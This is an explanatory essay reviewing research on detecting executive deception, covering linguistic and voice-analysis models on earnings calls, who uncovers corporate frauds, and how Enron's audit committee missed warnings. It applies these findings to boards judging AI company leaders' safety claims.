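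Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012) used similar software in *The Power of Voice* to measure positive and negative emotion in executives' voices on earnings calls. The emotion executives showed when analysts pressed them with questions helped predict the company's later performance. This may well be useful to investors, but an executive who has just read a weak sales forecast may sound anxious while answering every question truthfully.

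The software has performed poorly as a lie detector in independent tests. Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009), in *Stress and Deception in Speech*, tested Layered Voice Analysis on recordings of 24 men and 24 women who spoke truthfully or deceptively under varying levels of stress. The software performed at chance level, and two teams of operators had high false positive rates. Harnsberger and colleagues argue that too little stress among the campus volunteers wouldn't explain these results, because the software should then have produced almost no false alarms.

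Horvath, Mccloughan and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth*, tested layered voice analysis software on 74 recordings of police questioning, where the stakes were real. Two operators using the software correctly judged 48% of the truth-tellers and 25% of the deceivers. Three interviewers who just listened to the recordings correctly judged 68% of the truth-tellers and 71% of the deceivers. Horvath and colleagues suggest that when users report success with the software, it may be due to the operator's own judgment.

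A study of 319 arrestees in an Oklahoma jail, described in Science News' *The Truth Hurts*, also failed to find a reliable vocal sign of lying. In a 2007 review, Eriksson and Lacerda found no scientific evidence for manufacturers' claims about voice-based lie detectors.

The same technology could work on chief executives and fail on suspects because it was tested differently. The police studies checked its verdict on each person, while Hobson and colleagues looked for a statistical relationship across many calls, which can exist even when individual verdicts are nearly worthless. The software might also respond to something else that goes with accounting trouble, such as worry about a struggling business. Hobson and colleagues warn that another emotion could explain their results. They also couldn't document how the software produces its scores, because the manufacturer keeps that secret.

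That secrecy would be a serious problem for a board. If directors questioned a chief executive's honesty because of a voice score, the executive could reasonably ask what the software had measured, and the directors couldn't answer. Hobson and colleagues asked experienced auditors to listen for dissonance, but that experiment doesn't offer independent support for the scores, because the researchers used software scores to choose most of the recordings.

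### Newer models measure how executives sound

Researchers now train their own voice models on earnings calls because general emotion models don't transfer well. Ewertz, Knickrehm and colleagues (2025), in *Listen Closely*, found that existing models were almost perfect at classifying recordings of actors like those used to train them, but did no better than chance on real executives, presumably because actors express emotion more obviously. The researchers then built FinVoc2Vec, a model adapted to earnings calls. It beat chance, and its tone scores were related to future company performance.

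*The Sound of Confidence* describes another specialised model. Its developers trained it on 500,000 sentences from earnings calls, then used 5,000 sentences that people had marked as confident, neutral or unconfident. It matched human impressions of confidence better than general-purpose AI models that can process audio. *Fear Cautions, Anger Commands* (2025) reports that fear in executives' voices at large American companies predicted later poor performance, especially when the company had just announced good earnings.

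The fear result is the most relevant to candour, because an executive who sounds frightened while delivering good news might know something investors don't. The executive might also expect a difficult year and have said so. The models measure how someone sounds, and confidence is an especially poor guide to honesty because an executive who sincerely believes a false claim will probably sound confident about it.

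Unlike word counts, language models can recognise that "awful" means "very" in one sentence of a transcript and "bad" in another, or that a long answer never addressed the question. Finance researchers have used them to predict share returns from calls, including calls held after the period used to develop the method. Predicting returns is easier to study than detecting deception, though, because researchers can check the prediction for every company against its share price within days or months.

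A convincing test of a language model as a deception detector would need calls from later years and from companies that weren't used to develop it. It would also have to account for the possibility that the model's training data includes news stories about a fraud, a problem that Larcker and Zakolyukina's word counts didn't have. Given a call from before the fraud came out, the model could identify the company and use that coverage to "predict" the scandal. Deleting the company's name may not prevent this, since the products and dates can also identify it.

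The safest solution is to test the model on calls whose outcomes became public only after its training data ends, but those outcomes can take years to emerge. The last calls Larcker and Zakolyukina studied were in May 2007, and they searched for enforcement releases up to March 2011. With a similar wait, researchers couldn't fully score a test on calls from 2026 until about 2030. By then, several generations of newer models would have replaced the one they tested.

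### Executives can learn what the software looks for

A method that works on old calls may stop working once executives know about it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied companies' written filings. They used automated downloads and whether the company's investors used AI to estimate how many of a filing's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that software would count as negative.

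The timing supports this explanation. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that tend to be negative in business writing, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words. Cao and colleagues used the 2018 release of the language model BERT as a second test. The effect was stronger among companies with more to gain from sounding positive.

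A fixed word list goes out of date even if no one deliberately avoids the words on it. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list have become less negative over time in annual reports.

Neither result concerns lying. It's harder to control one's words in a live conversation than in a document, but executives can prepare for calls too. Investor relations firms told Larcker and Zakolyukina that management teams sometimes rehearse answers to likely questions at length. Voice coaching made speakers sound less emotional in an experiment with 94 MBA students, described in Smith School of Business' *Tapes Tell All*.

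A company could now go further and have a language model rewrite draft answers until they score lower on the company's own deception detector, without having to change the facts in them. So a published list of suspicious words is a much weaker tool than evidence a director keeps from an executive during questioning.

### Applying these methods to AI leaders

The word lists would work poorly on statements about AI safety. Suppose an AI company executive says, "Our testers found serious problems. The model could cause harm, and fixing this vulnerability will be difficult." That warning is candid, but it contains five words on Larcker and Zakolyukina's list of extremely negative words. Under the enforcement label, such words made a finance chief's call more likely to count as deceptive. If the executive said instead, "We're confident the model is secure, and we've been careful", three words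 would count as extremely positive, whether or not the statement was true. Extremely positive words were a warning sign for chief executives.

There are too few AI companies to build a new model from their leaders' own statements. If ten frontier AI companies each held four calls a year for four years, there would be 160 calls. If 1.6% of them were deceptive, the rate under the enforcement label, researchers would have two or three deceptive examples to learn from. Larcker and Zakolyukina had 274 and still got mostly false alarms. Interviews and blog posts would add more words, but from the same few people.

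The researchers would also have to decide which statements were false. Accounting has rules about what counts as an error and a formal way to correct one, though a restatement is still only a rough guide to who lied. Safety claims have no such rules or correction process. If an executive says a model's risk is low and no disaster follows, the claim may have been right, or the company may have been lucky. An executive who says "we tested this thoroughly" may be using a standard that nobody has written down.

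Rehearsal might matter less than expected. Larcker and Zakolyukina found that executives' prepared opening remarks were about as useful to the model as their answers to questions. They suspect that people keep some of their natural style even when delivering a script. But lawyers, researchers and communications staff may all have edited a company's written statements. Larcker and Zakolyukina avoided annual reports for this reason, and the same objection applies to a safety report or launch announcement that carries the chief executive's name.

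AI leaders give long interviews, so a researcher might be able to learn how each of them normally talks. But people talk differently to a friendly podcast host than to a Senate committee, and differently about a new product than about a safety failure. To separate those differences from deception, the researcher would need many statements by the same person, on similar subjects and to similar audiences, that other evidence had already shown to be true or false.

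A board could make better use of transcripts by comparing what executives claim on different occasions. Suppose the chief executive said in March that outside experts had tested a model for six weeks, but in September said only that outside experts "had access" to its successor. A language model could find that change in hundreds of pages within seconds. The change may have a harmless explanation, but a director could then ask whether the experts tested the successor, and for how long. The testing contract and access logs should contain the answer.

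## Who uncovered 216 corporate frauds

Researchers test deception software on frauds that someone has already uncovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, while auditors and the SEC, whose job includes policing company accounts, exposed relatively few.

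### How the researchers chose the cases

Law firms tend to sue on shareholders' behalf after any sharp fall in a share price, so the researchers expected almost every important fraud at a large company to lead to a class action. They started with 2,171 class actions and narrowed them down:

1. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases.
2. They removed suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with some special types, such as suits about mutual fund trading. That left 230.
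3. They removed 14 cases in which the company couldn't have known at the time that its optimistic statements would turn out wrong.

Nearly all of the remaining 216 companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues call the cases frauds for convenience, but acknowledge that some may have involved gross negligence or mistakes.

In their working paper of the same name, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) had 230 cases and credited employees with 19% of discoveries. This section uses the published figures, which differ slightly. The working paper also describes a case the researchers dropped that resembles a dispute over AI safety more closely than most accounting frauds do. Shareholders alleged that the cruise company Carnival had broken safety rules and played down safety problems on its ships, several of which had had fires or mechanical failures. Carnival settled for $3.4 million.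 The researchers left the case out because a company so dependent on its reputation had good reason to settle even if the claim was weak.

### How they identified the discoverer

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the process that exposed the fraud. This wasn't always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually known as the Enron whistleblower. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers classified each case separately, and the researchers classified them all again a year later. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, so investors seem to have learned something important then.

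Some of the classifications are uncertain. An employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who got the credit. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, are even harder to identify because they have reason to stay hidden. The researchers credited them whenever bets against a company's shares had been unusually high in the three months before the news came out, which raised their total from 5 cases to 22. Unusual betting shows that some investors suspected trouble, but not that they exposed it.

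After this adjustment, management or the board had revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. The other 152 break down as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when larger settlements and fines count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
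| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Banks and stock exchanges exposed none.

The 64 cases that companies disclosed themselves are weak evidence of how well boards detect fraud. Most came out after a change of management or during a financial crisis. But a board that stops a fraud early may keep it out of the news, in which case it wouldn't appear in the data.

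### Access to information

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by how easily each group comes across evidence and what its members gain by speaking up. An employee may learn of a fraud by doing their job, while a short seller usually has to work it out from public filings. Industry regulators also pick up useful information while doing other work.

One case in Dyck and colleagues' online appendix shows how this can work with safety. In 1998, maintenance workers at America West Airlines made unusually many complaints to a safety hotline at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA put the airline on a watch list and fined it $5 million. America West, which had previously described the extra inspections as routine, acknowledged problems with its maintenance. Shareholders sued, and the airline settled for $15 million. The workers had something to gain from complaining, because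 they were in a dispute with the company over its use of outside contractors, but that didn't make their complaints wrong.

The researchers also estimated how much access and rewards mattered by comparing the ten groups that could have exposed each fraud. Groups without inside access were about 15 percentage points less likely to expose it. A financial reward raised the chance by about 23 points, and a possible career benefit raised it by about 11. When the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, the effect of access was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because a large enough fraud is worth investigating even without inside access. These estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that all auditors and employees had inside access and that no one else did.

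### What employees gain and lose

An American law, the False Claims Act, makes it possible to test whether rewards matter. Someone who reveals a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most relevant in industries that do a lot of business with the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in the table's data (41%), but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%).

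Seven cases is a small number, and healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. The researchers checked whether the difference arose because employees speak up more in regulated industries, or because they see more of what executives do in companies with fewer layers of management. Neither explanation accounted for it.

A common worry is that rewards encourage false accusations. Among the large companies in the original data, 13 of 30 healthcare suits were frivolous by the researchers' definition (dismissed or settled for less than $3 million), compared with 272 of 471 in other industries. That's mildly reassuring, but shareholders brought these suits, so we can't tell from them how many employees made false claims in the hope of a reward. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the working paper, raises the possibility that rewards make colleagues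 distrust each other. The researchers knew of no evidence that this had happened, but thought it needed more study.

Without a reward, an employee usually has little to gain and a lot to lose. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. One of them, George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." In over a third of the cases, the employees kept their names out of the news.

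The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers at listed companies more protection against dismissal. Employees' share of discoveries then fell from 18% to 13%. Only 38 of the cases came after the change, too few to show that the protection was useless, but there is no sign that it helped. A protected employee may still miss out on promotions, and job protection does little good if the fraud bankrupts the company.

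Dyck and colleagues recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress did something similar in 2010 by letting the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in larger securities cases. An employee might qualify for showing that an AI company had misled investors about safety, but might not if the company had misled only its users or its board.

### Auditors and journalists

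Auditors have excellent access to a company's accounts, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed the fraud. The researchers found no clear evidence that whistleblowing won auditors new clients. This fits Hobson and colleagues' suggestion that auditors learn from experience to avoid raising false alarms.

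The share of externally discovered frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley had moved the power to hire and fire auditors from management to the audit committee, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen had shown that missing a fraud could bring down an accounting firm. Several other rules changed at about the same time, so nobody can say which change caused the increase.

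Journalists were more likely to benefit. Of 17 who exposed frauds, three (18%) had better jobs a year later and none had a worse one. Among reporters in similar jobs at the same publications, 10% had moved up and 12% had moved down. Nearly all the newspaper stories appeared in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, and journalists did best on the largest frauds. They have much less reason to spend months investigating a technical violation at a little-known company.

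### Analysts

Analysts exposed 21 of the 152 frauds. According to Dyck and colleagues, the alleged frauds that analysts exposed had lasted a median of about nine months, compared with 17 months for those that employees exposed. Analysts may simply be good at noticing the kinds of problem that show up early in public information.

The cable company Adelphia is a good example of what an analyst can achieve with a question. In 2002 it disclosed $2.3 billion of debt that it had kept off its balance sheet. Analysts asked what assets secured the debt, and the company couldn't give them a satisfactory answer. It turned out that the family controlling Adelphia had been using the borrowing to buy the company's shares. Adelphia later restated its accounts and went bankrupt, and two members of the family went to prison. (The researchers eventually credited this case to short sellers because of the unusual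 betting beforehand.)

But analysts also have reasons to stay quiet. Their employers may want to sell investment banking services to the companies they cover. An analyst who is wrong along with everyone else suffers less than one who is wrong alone. Until the SEC banned selective disclosure in 2000, an analyst who criticized a company could also lose private access to its executives.

Half of the analysts who exposed frauds were already on an annual list of the best in their field, compared with 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. Exposing a fraud didn't make them significantly more likely to be promoted. It may have helped them keep their ranking over the next two years, but that result comes from only 34 observations. Established analysts can perhaps risk annoying a company, while a junior analyst who is probably right may prefer to wait.

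### Companies choose who asks the questions

Even an analyst who wants to ask a difficult question may not get the chance. In *Casting Conference Calls*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2020) examined which analysts got to speak on earnings calls. Companies commonly use software that shows them who is on the line and who wants to ask a question. Executives and their staff then privately tell the operator whom to call on and in what order.

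On a typical American call, fewer than four of the roughly ten analysts covering the company asked a question. Those who did had rated the company's shares slightly higher over the previous year, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.61 for the rest. Analysts had a 38% chance of speaking on average, and those whose rating was one point higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to speak.

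The difference is small on average, but Cohen and colleagues found that it was larger when executives had more to hide or more to gain. Companies favoured friendly analysts more than usual when they had only just met analysts' profit forecasts, were about to issue shares, or had executives who were about to sell their own shares. Companies that favoured friendly analysts had more disappointing results the next quarter and more restatements later. Betting against these companies and on the others would have earned about 15% to 18% a year more than standard risk factors predict.

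Cohen and colleagues use a 2007 call by Sealed Air, which makes Bubble Wrap, to illustrate the pattern. Eleven analysts covered the company, but only some with especially high ratings took part. They joked with the chief executive and asked few substantive questions. Three months later, Sealed Air missed expectations, and its shares fell 7%.

Critical analysts might just be less interested in asking questions. The researchers couldn't rule this out directly because neither the companies nor the largest call provider would say who had asked to speak. Instead, they looked at calls that ended with a statement that no more questions were waiting, where the company presumably hadn't turned anyone away. On those calls, friendlier questioners did not predict significantly worse returns. This makes deliberate selection more likely, but it doesn't show what happened on any particular call.

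This selection is legal, and every answer on the call may be true. An AI company can be similarly selective in deciding which journalists to brief or which outside experts get early access to a model. Directors are in a better position than the researchers were because they can ask the company who requested access and whom it turned down.

### How much fraud does nobody find?

All of these cases eventually came out. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) estimates how many frauds stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and suddenly had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to search for old problems, and so did journalists and short sellers looking for the next Enron.

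The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The calculation depends on two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud.
- The extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

If both are true, then:

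share of fraud normally found = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients had an exposed fraud, the normal system would catch one fraud in three.

The estimated share was about a quarter in the 2014 draft and ranged from 29% to 52% in the final version, depending on the measure of misconduct. The researchers' best estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). They based it on restatements and auditor-detected frauds, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of problems.

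In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. Dividing this by the 33% detection rate suggests that about 10% were committing one, whether or not anyone found it. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud suits alone would lower the estimate to about 7%. The figure for accounting violations more serious than clerical errors was 41% of companies, but many of those violations may have been unimportant or unintentional.

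The second assumption is almost certainly false, since even very suspicious auditors miss things, and that would make the true amount of hidden fraud larger than the estimate. The true amount would be smaller if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, but the researchers found no sign of this in the years before the collapse. By 2004 to 2006, the former clients were no more likely than other companies to have an exposed fraud. Nervous new auditors may also have insisted on correcting doubtful but honest decisions by their predecessors, which is harder to rule out. Some of what looks like hidden misconduct would then be a difference of opinion about accounting.

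If only a third of frauds come out, as this rough estimate suggests, some of the apparent false alarms from Larcker and Zakolyukina's model may have been correct. A long period without a scandal would also be weak evidence that a company's executives have been candid.

### Newer evidence on tips

Tips have also uncovered many later frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), based on a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases they investigated from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, almost three times as many as any other method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. External audits uncovered no more than 3% of the cases.

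These figures aren't directly comparable with Dyck and colleagues' because most of the cases are a different kind of crime. About 90% involved someone stealing or misusing an employer's assets, such as by submitting false invoices, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. Most of the companies were victims and had good reason to catch the culprit, whereas leaders who are misleading investors may not want anyone to look. The sample also depends on which cases members investigated and chose to report.

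The difference between junior and senior culprits is more relevant to boards. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before discovery, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. ACFE also found that whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, who may lack the power to challenge a chief executive.

### Who would uncover a false safety claim?

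Most of the people who exposed the 216 frauds would find it harder to expose a false claim about AI safety. Financial fraud usually leaves records outside the company, such as bank statements and customers' invoices, and it creates victims who can count their losses. If an AI company skips a safety test, its customers may never notice. The only records may be on the company's computers, and there may be no victims unless something goes badly wrong.

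Short sellers and analysts also have less financial incentive to investigate an AI company's safety claims. A short seller profits from exposing a false claim only if the share price then falls. That might happen if the claim was about revenue, but investors might not care about a missing safety test, and a private company has no publicly traded shares to bet against. Analysts have similar priorities because their clients pay them to predict profits. Journalists may do better, since frontier AI companies are famous and a safety scandal at one would be a major story, but they would probably need a source inside the company.

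That leaves employees as the people most likely to discover the deception. Several might know that staff had removed a failed test from a safety review, and some could understand why it mattered. Newer laws protect some AI whistleblowers, but protection alone doesn't seem to have made employees more likely to expose financial fraud. AI whistleblowers also need to be able to tell someone who can obtain and understand the test records. The mechanics at America West could call an agency that already had inspectors, maintenance standards and the power to fine the airline.

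## Enron's audit committee and what later studies of audit committees found

An employee who knows a company's safety claim is false could take the evidence to the board's audit committee, which can obtain records that journalists and investors never see. Enron had an experienced audit committee before the company collapsed in December 2001, and two investigations described in detail what the committee's members heard, asked and missed.

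*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's own board commissioned, drew on interviews with more than 65 people, but Enron's former finance chief declined to answer most questions and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, didn't let its staff take part. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events under investigation, so only the other two, who joined the board later, judged the directors' conduct. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also investigated, and published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). It subpoenaed over a million pages, and its staff interviewed 13 past and present directors for three to eight hours each.

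### Who sat on the committee

The committee had six members in 2001. Robert Jaedicke, its chairman for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. John Wakeham, a British lord, was a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. The others were Ronnie Chan, Wendy Gramm, Paulo Ferraz Pereira and John Mendelsohn, the president of a cancer centre. The subcommittee thought only Mendelsohn seemed unfamiliar with complex accounting.

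Some audit committee members had financial ties to Enron. Wakeham received $6,000 a month as a consultant, and Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given money to Mendelsohn's cancer centre and to the university where Gramm worked. Experts told the senators that such ties make directors reluctant to challenge management. They may be right, but Wakeham was the only director who recalled worrying that Andersen was too close to Enron's managers.

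The board had five regular meetings a year, and committee meetings usually lasted one or two hours. Outside those meetings, Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen, and no other member of the audit committee had ever contacted the firm about Enron.

### The warnings that reached the directors

In February 1999, the committee met in London for about 90 minutes. Andersen's partners handed out a page that rated Enron's main accounting issues as high, medium or low risk, and every issue received at least one "high". The lead partner had written on his own copy that many of the practices "push limits" and that others could well disagree. The directors didn't receive that copy, but a lawyer for another partner at the meeting told the subcommittee that the group had discussed what the note said.

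Jaedicke testified that he knew Enron's transactions were high-risk, but did not remember hearing that its accounting pushed limits. He said Andersen usually expressed comfort with the transactions, even when management had left the room. Andersen recommended no change at the London meeting, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. The firm gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

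Both accounts could be accurate, because an auditor can call a practice risky and still approve it. A director could have learned more by asking which practices another accounting firm might reject, and what Enron's profits would be without them.

The directors also knew about a serious conflict of interest. In 1999, they let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. Fastow knew which assets Enron wanted to sell and how badly, and stood to profit if the partnerships got a good price. To protect Enron, the board required the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer to approve every deal, and the audit committee to review the deals once a year.

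For its first review, in February 2000, the committee received one sheet listing eight deals, each described in no more than ten words. Members went through it with Causey in 15 to 30 minutes, according to the subcommittee. Powers and colleagues put the length of the reviews at 10 to 15 minutes. A year later, the committee spent about the same time on a two-page list of twelve deals.

The approval forms for Enron's deals with the partnerships were typically only a few pages long, but no member of the committee ever asked to see one. Powers and colleagues found that some forms were missing or unsigned, and that staff had completed others after the deal closed. The boxes confirming that staff had followed the rules were already ticked when the forms were issued. In at least 13 deals with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow, directly or indirectly. A director who asked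 for a few forms might have found within an hour that the controls weren't working.

### How the Raptors hid losses

A group of transactions called the Raptors did the most damage to Enron's accounts. Enron owned investments that might lose value, and to avoid reporting the losses, it set up separate companies that promised to cover them. LJM2 put $30 million into each company but got that money back, plus about $10 million in profit, within six months. That left the companies with mostly Enron's own shares, or contracts for them.

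If one of Enron's investments lost $100 million, the Raptor company would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron could record the amount owed as a gain that cancelled the loss. But the company could pay only with what Enron had given it, so Enron was insuring itself. The arrangement would fail if Enron's share price and its investments fell at the same time, as they did in late 2000 and early 2001. Powers and colleagues estimated that such transactions inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

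Management presented the first Raptor to the board's finance committee in May 2000. The first risk on its list was "accounting scrutiny". According to handwritten notes from the meeting, the transaction did not transfer economic risk, which is what a genuine hedge is meant to do. The board approved the proposal the next day. Powers and colleagues thought that, given the list of risks, the board should have sent the proposal to the audit committee for a searching discussion with Andersen.

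### What management and the auditor held back

The directors also lacked important information, as this comparison shows:

| Subject | What directors heard | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Fastow's partnerships in 1999 | There were eight | There were ten |
| LJM2's expected annual return | About 18%, in May 2000 | 51%, according to Fastow's presentation to LJM2's investors that October |
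| The Raptors' finances in February 2001 | Apparently nothing about a shortfall | Two of them owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay |
| Andersen's opinion in February 2001 | It had found no material weaknesses | Its partners had discussed serious concerns a week earlier |
| An employee's warning in 2001 | An anonymous employee was worried about the partnerships | The letter warned of accounting scandals and singled out the Raptors |

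Causey told investigators that he hadn't known the list of deals was incomplete. Powers and colleagues also note that deals made after May 2000 may explain part of the increase in LJM2's expected return.

The fourth row is especially discouraging because the committee seems to have followed the standard advice to meet auditors without management present. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They reportedly decided to suggest that a special board committee review the partnerships' deals. Two of the partners attended the audit committee's meeting a week later. Powers and colleagues heard that the committee met the two without management and asked whether they had any concerns, but found no evidence that either partner raised one.

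Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting. When a senator asked whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, Jaedicke said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long". An auditor who can speak freely in a private meeting still has a financial reason to stay quiet.

The employee in the last row was Sherron Watkins, who wrote to Lay in August 2001. Lay and Enron's general counsel asked the law firm Vinson & Elkins to look into the letter, although the firm had worked on some of the transactions. The firm agreed not to question Andersen's accounting advice. It interviewed eight Enron officers, two Andersen partners and Watkins. In October its lawyers told the audit committee they had found no need for a wider investigation.

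The outside directors whom the subcommittee interviewed said they didn't see the letter until Enron had begun to collapse, and that nobody had mentioned the Raptors when describing it to them. None of them had asked who wrote it. Directors have good reason not to press for a whistleblower's name, but these directors could have asked for a copy with the name removed.

### Were the directors deceived?

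All 13 Enron directors who gave interviews denied that the board had failed in its oversight, and said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and the company's lawyers. Winokur told the senators that being a director was a "part-time job" and that nobody could fairly criticise the board for failing to fix problems that others had concealed.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accepted that management had sometimes misled the board but concluded that "much of what was wrong at Enron was not concealed". The directors had heard about the risky accounting, approved Fastow's conflict of interest and received figures that should have surprised them. For example, they learned that LJM2 had produced $2 billion in "funds flow" for Enron in six months, and Fastow said he spent only three hours a week on the partnerships, but no director asked how this was possible.

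Powers and colleagues blamed Enron's board for not demanding more information and not examining what it had, but not for failing to act on information that others had withheld.

The two investigations disagree about one clue. The list of deals that both committees saw in February 2001 included "Raptors I, II, III, IV", but the directors said they knew of only three Raptors. The subcommittee thought a simple question would have exposed the other one. Powers and colleagues were more forgiving, because the finance committee had reason to think the items on the list were all similar to the first Raptor, which it had reviewed.

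Hindsight probably made some clues look more obvious than they were. The Senate's investigators knew which transactions had failed, while the directors saw the fourth Raptor as one numeral on a two-page list. But hindsight doesn't explain why nobody read the approval forms. The directors had authorised an unusual conflict of interest on the condition that they would check the deals, and then relied on an executive's summary.

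### Do better committees go with fewer frauds?

Having an audit committee does not guarantee honest accounts. The Treadway Commission, an American inquiry into fraudulent reporting, found in 1987 that 69% of the public companies in a set of SEC fraud cases had an audit committee.

*An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 that hadn't. Outside directors, who are not company managers, made up a significantly larger share of the board at the companies without fraud. Having an audit committee made no significant difference.

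*Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) found that companies with more independent directors on the board and its audit committee were less likely to be involved in fraud. According to Accounting Today's *Study* (2004), the paper compared 133 companies accused of fraud between 1978 and 2001 with 133 others of similar size in the same industries.

Some studies also cover less serious problems. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, examined 88 restatements that involved no allegation of fraud. Restatements were less common at companies whose audit committees were independent and active, and at those with a financial expert on the committee. *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality* tested five characteristics, including independence and expertise, and reported that companies with larger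 committees had fewer restatements.

Financial expertise on an audit committee may matter less when the chief executive is powerful. *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness in Substance Versus in Form* (Lisic, Neal and colleagues, 2016) found that where the chief executive had little power, companies with more of this expertise had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. The link weakened as the chief executive's power increased, and eventually disappeared. An expert can recognise a bad answer from a chief executive but may be unable or unwilling to act on it.

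A board can't use these comparisons to work out how much its risk of fraud would fall if it appointed another independent director. Beasley chose equal numbers of companies with and without fraud, although fraud is much rarer in practice. This design can show which kinds of board have higher odds of fraud, but not how often companies with each kind of board commit it.

### Why this doesn't show that committees detect lies

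Audit committees could be associated with fewer frauds even if they never catch one. Executives who expect difficult questions may decide not to cheat, and honest executives may be more willing to accept independent directors.

The invented figures below show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Each row describes 1,000 companies, and outsiders eventually expose a third of the misreporting that committees don't stop.

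| Type of committee | Companies that start misreporting | Cases the committee quietly stops | Cases outsiders expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Strong, and deters misreporting | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong, and detects misreporting | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Strong, but has no effect because honest companies chose it | 30 | 0 | 10 |

A researcher who counts exposed frauds would see 20 cases at companies with weak committees and 10 at companies with strong ones, whichever explanation is right. The third row describes detection, but the public would never learn of the 30 cases that the committee stopped.

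Restatements are also hard to interpret, because a committee that finds an error may make the company correct its accounts publicly. Good detection can therefore increase the number of restatements, and a company with none could have accurate accounts or a committee that never looks for errors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers a somewhat better test because it forced some companies to change their audit committees, while others already met the new standards. Restatements fell more at the companies that had to change. This makes it less likely that the link between better committees and fewer restatements exists only because honest companies choose better committees, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The companies that had to change also began paying more for audits and hiring more specialised auditors, but those improvements didn't explain the fall in restatements.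 The committees may have caught errors before publication, or managers may have become more careful.

Directors may also notice a problem and leave. *More than solely reactive* examines departures from audit committees as a step directors take when they anticipate a misstatement. A director who resigns quietly may have detected something, but the resignation does little to help shareholders or the remaining directors. A board could ask to interview every departing committee member privately about any unresolved concerns.

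Based on this evidence, a board has good reason to want independent experts on its audit committee, because preventing deception is valuable even if nobody can measure it. But the board has much less reason to assume that the committee would notice if the chief executive lied to it.

### What a committee needs to catch a false claim

The Enron investigations are more useful than the statistical studies for understanding what helps a committee detect deception, because they show where Enron's committee might have gotten an answer by asking a different question.

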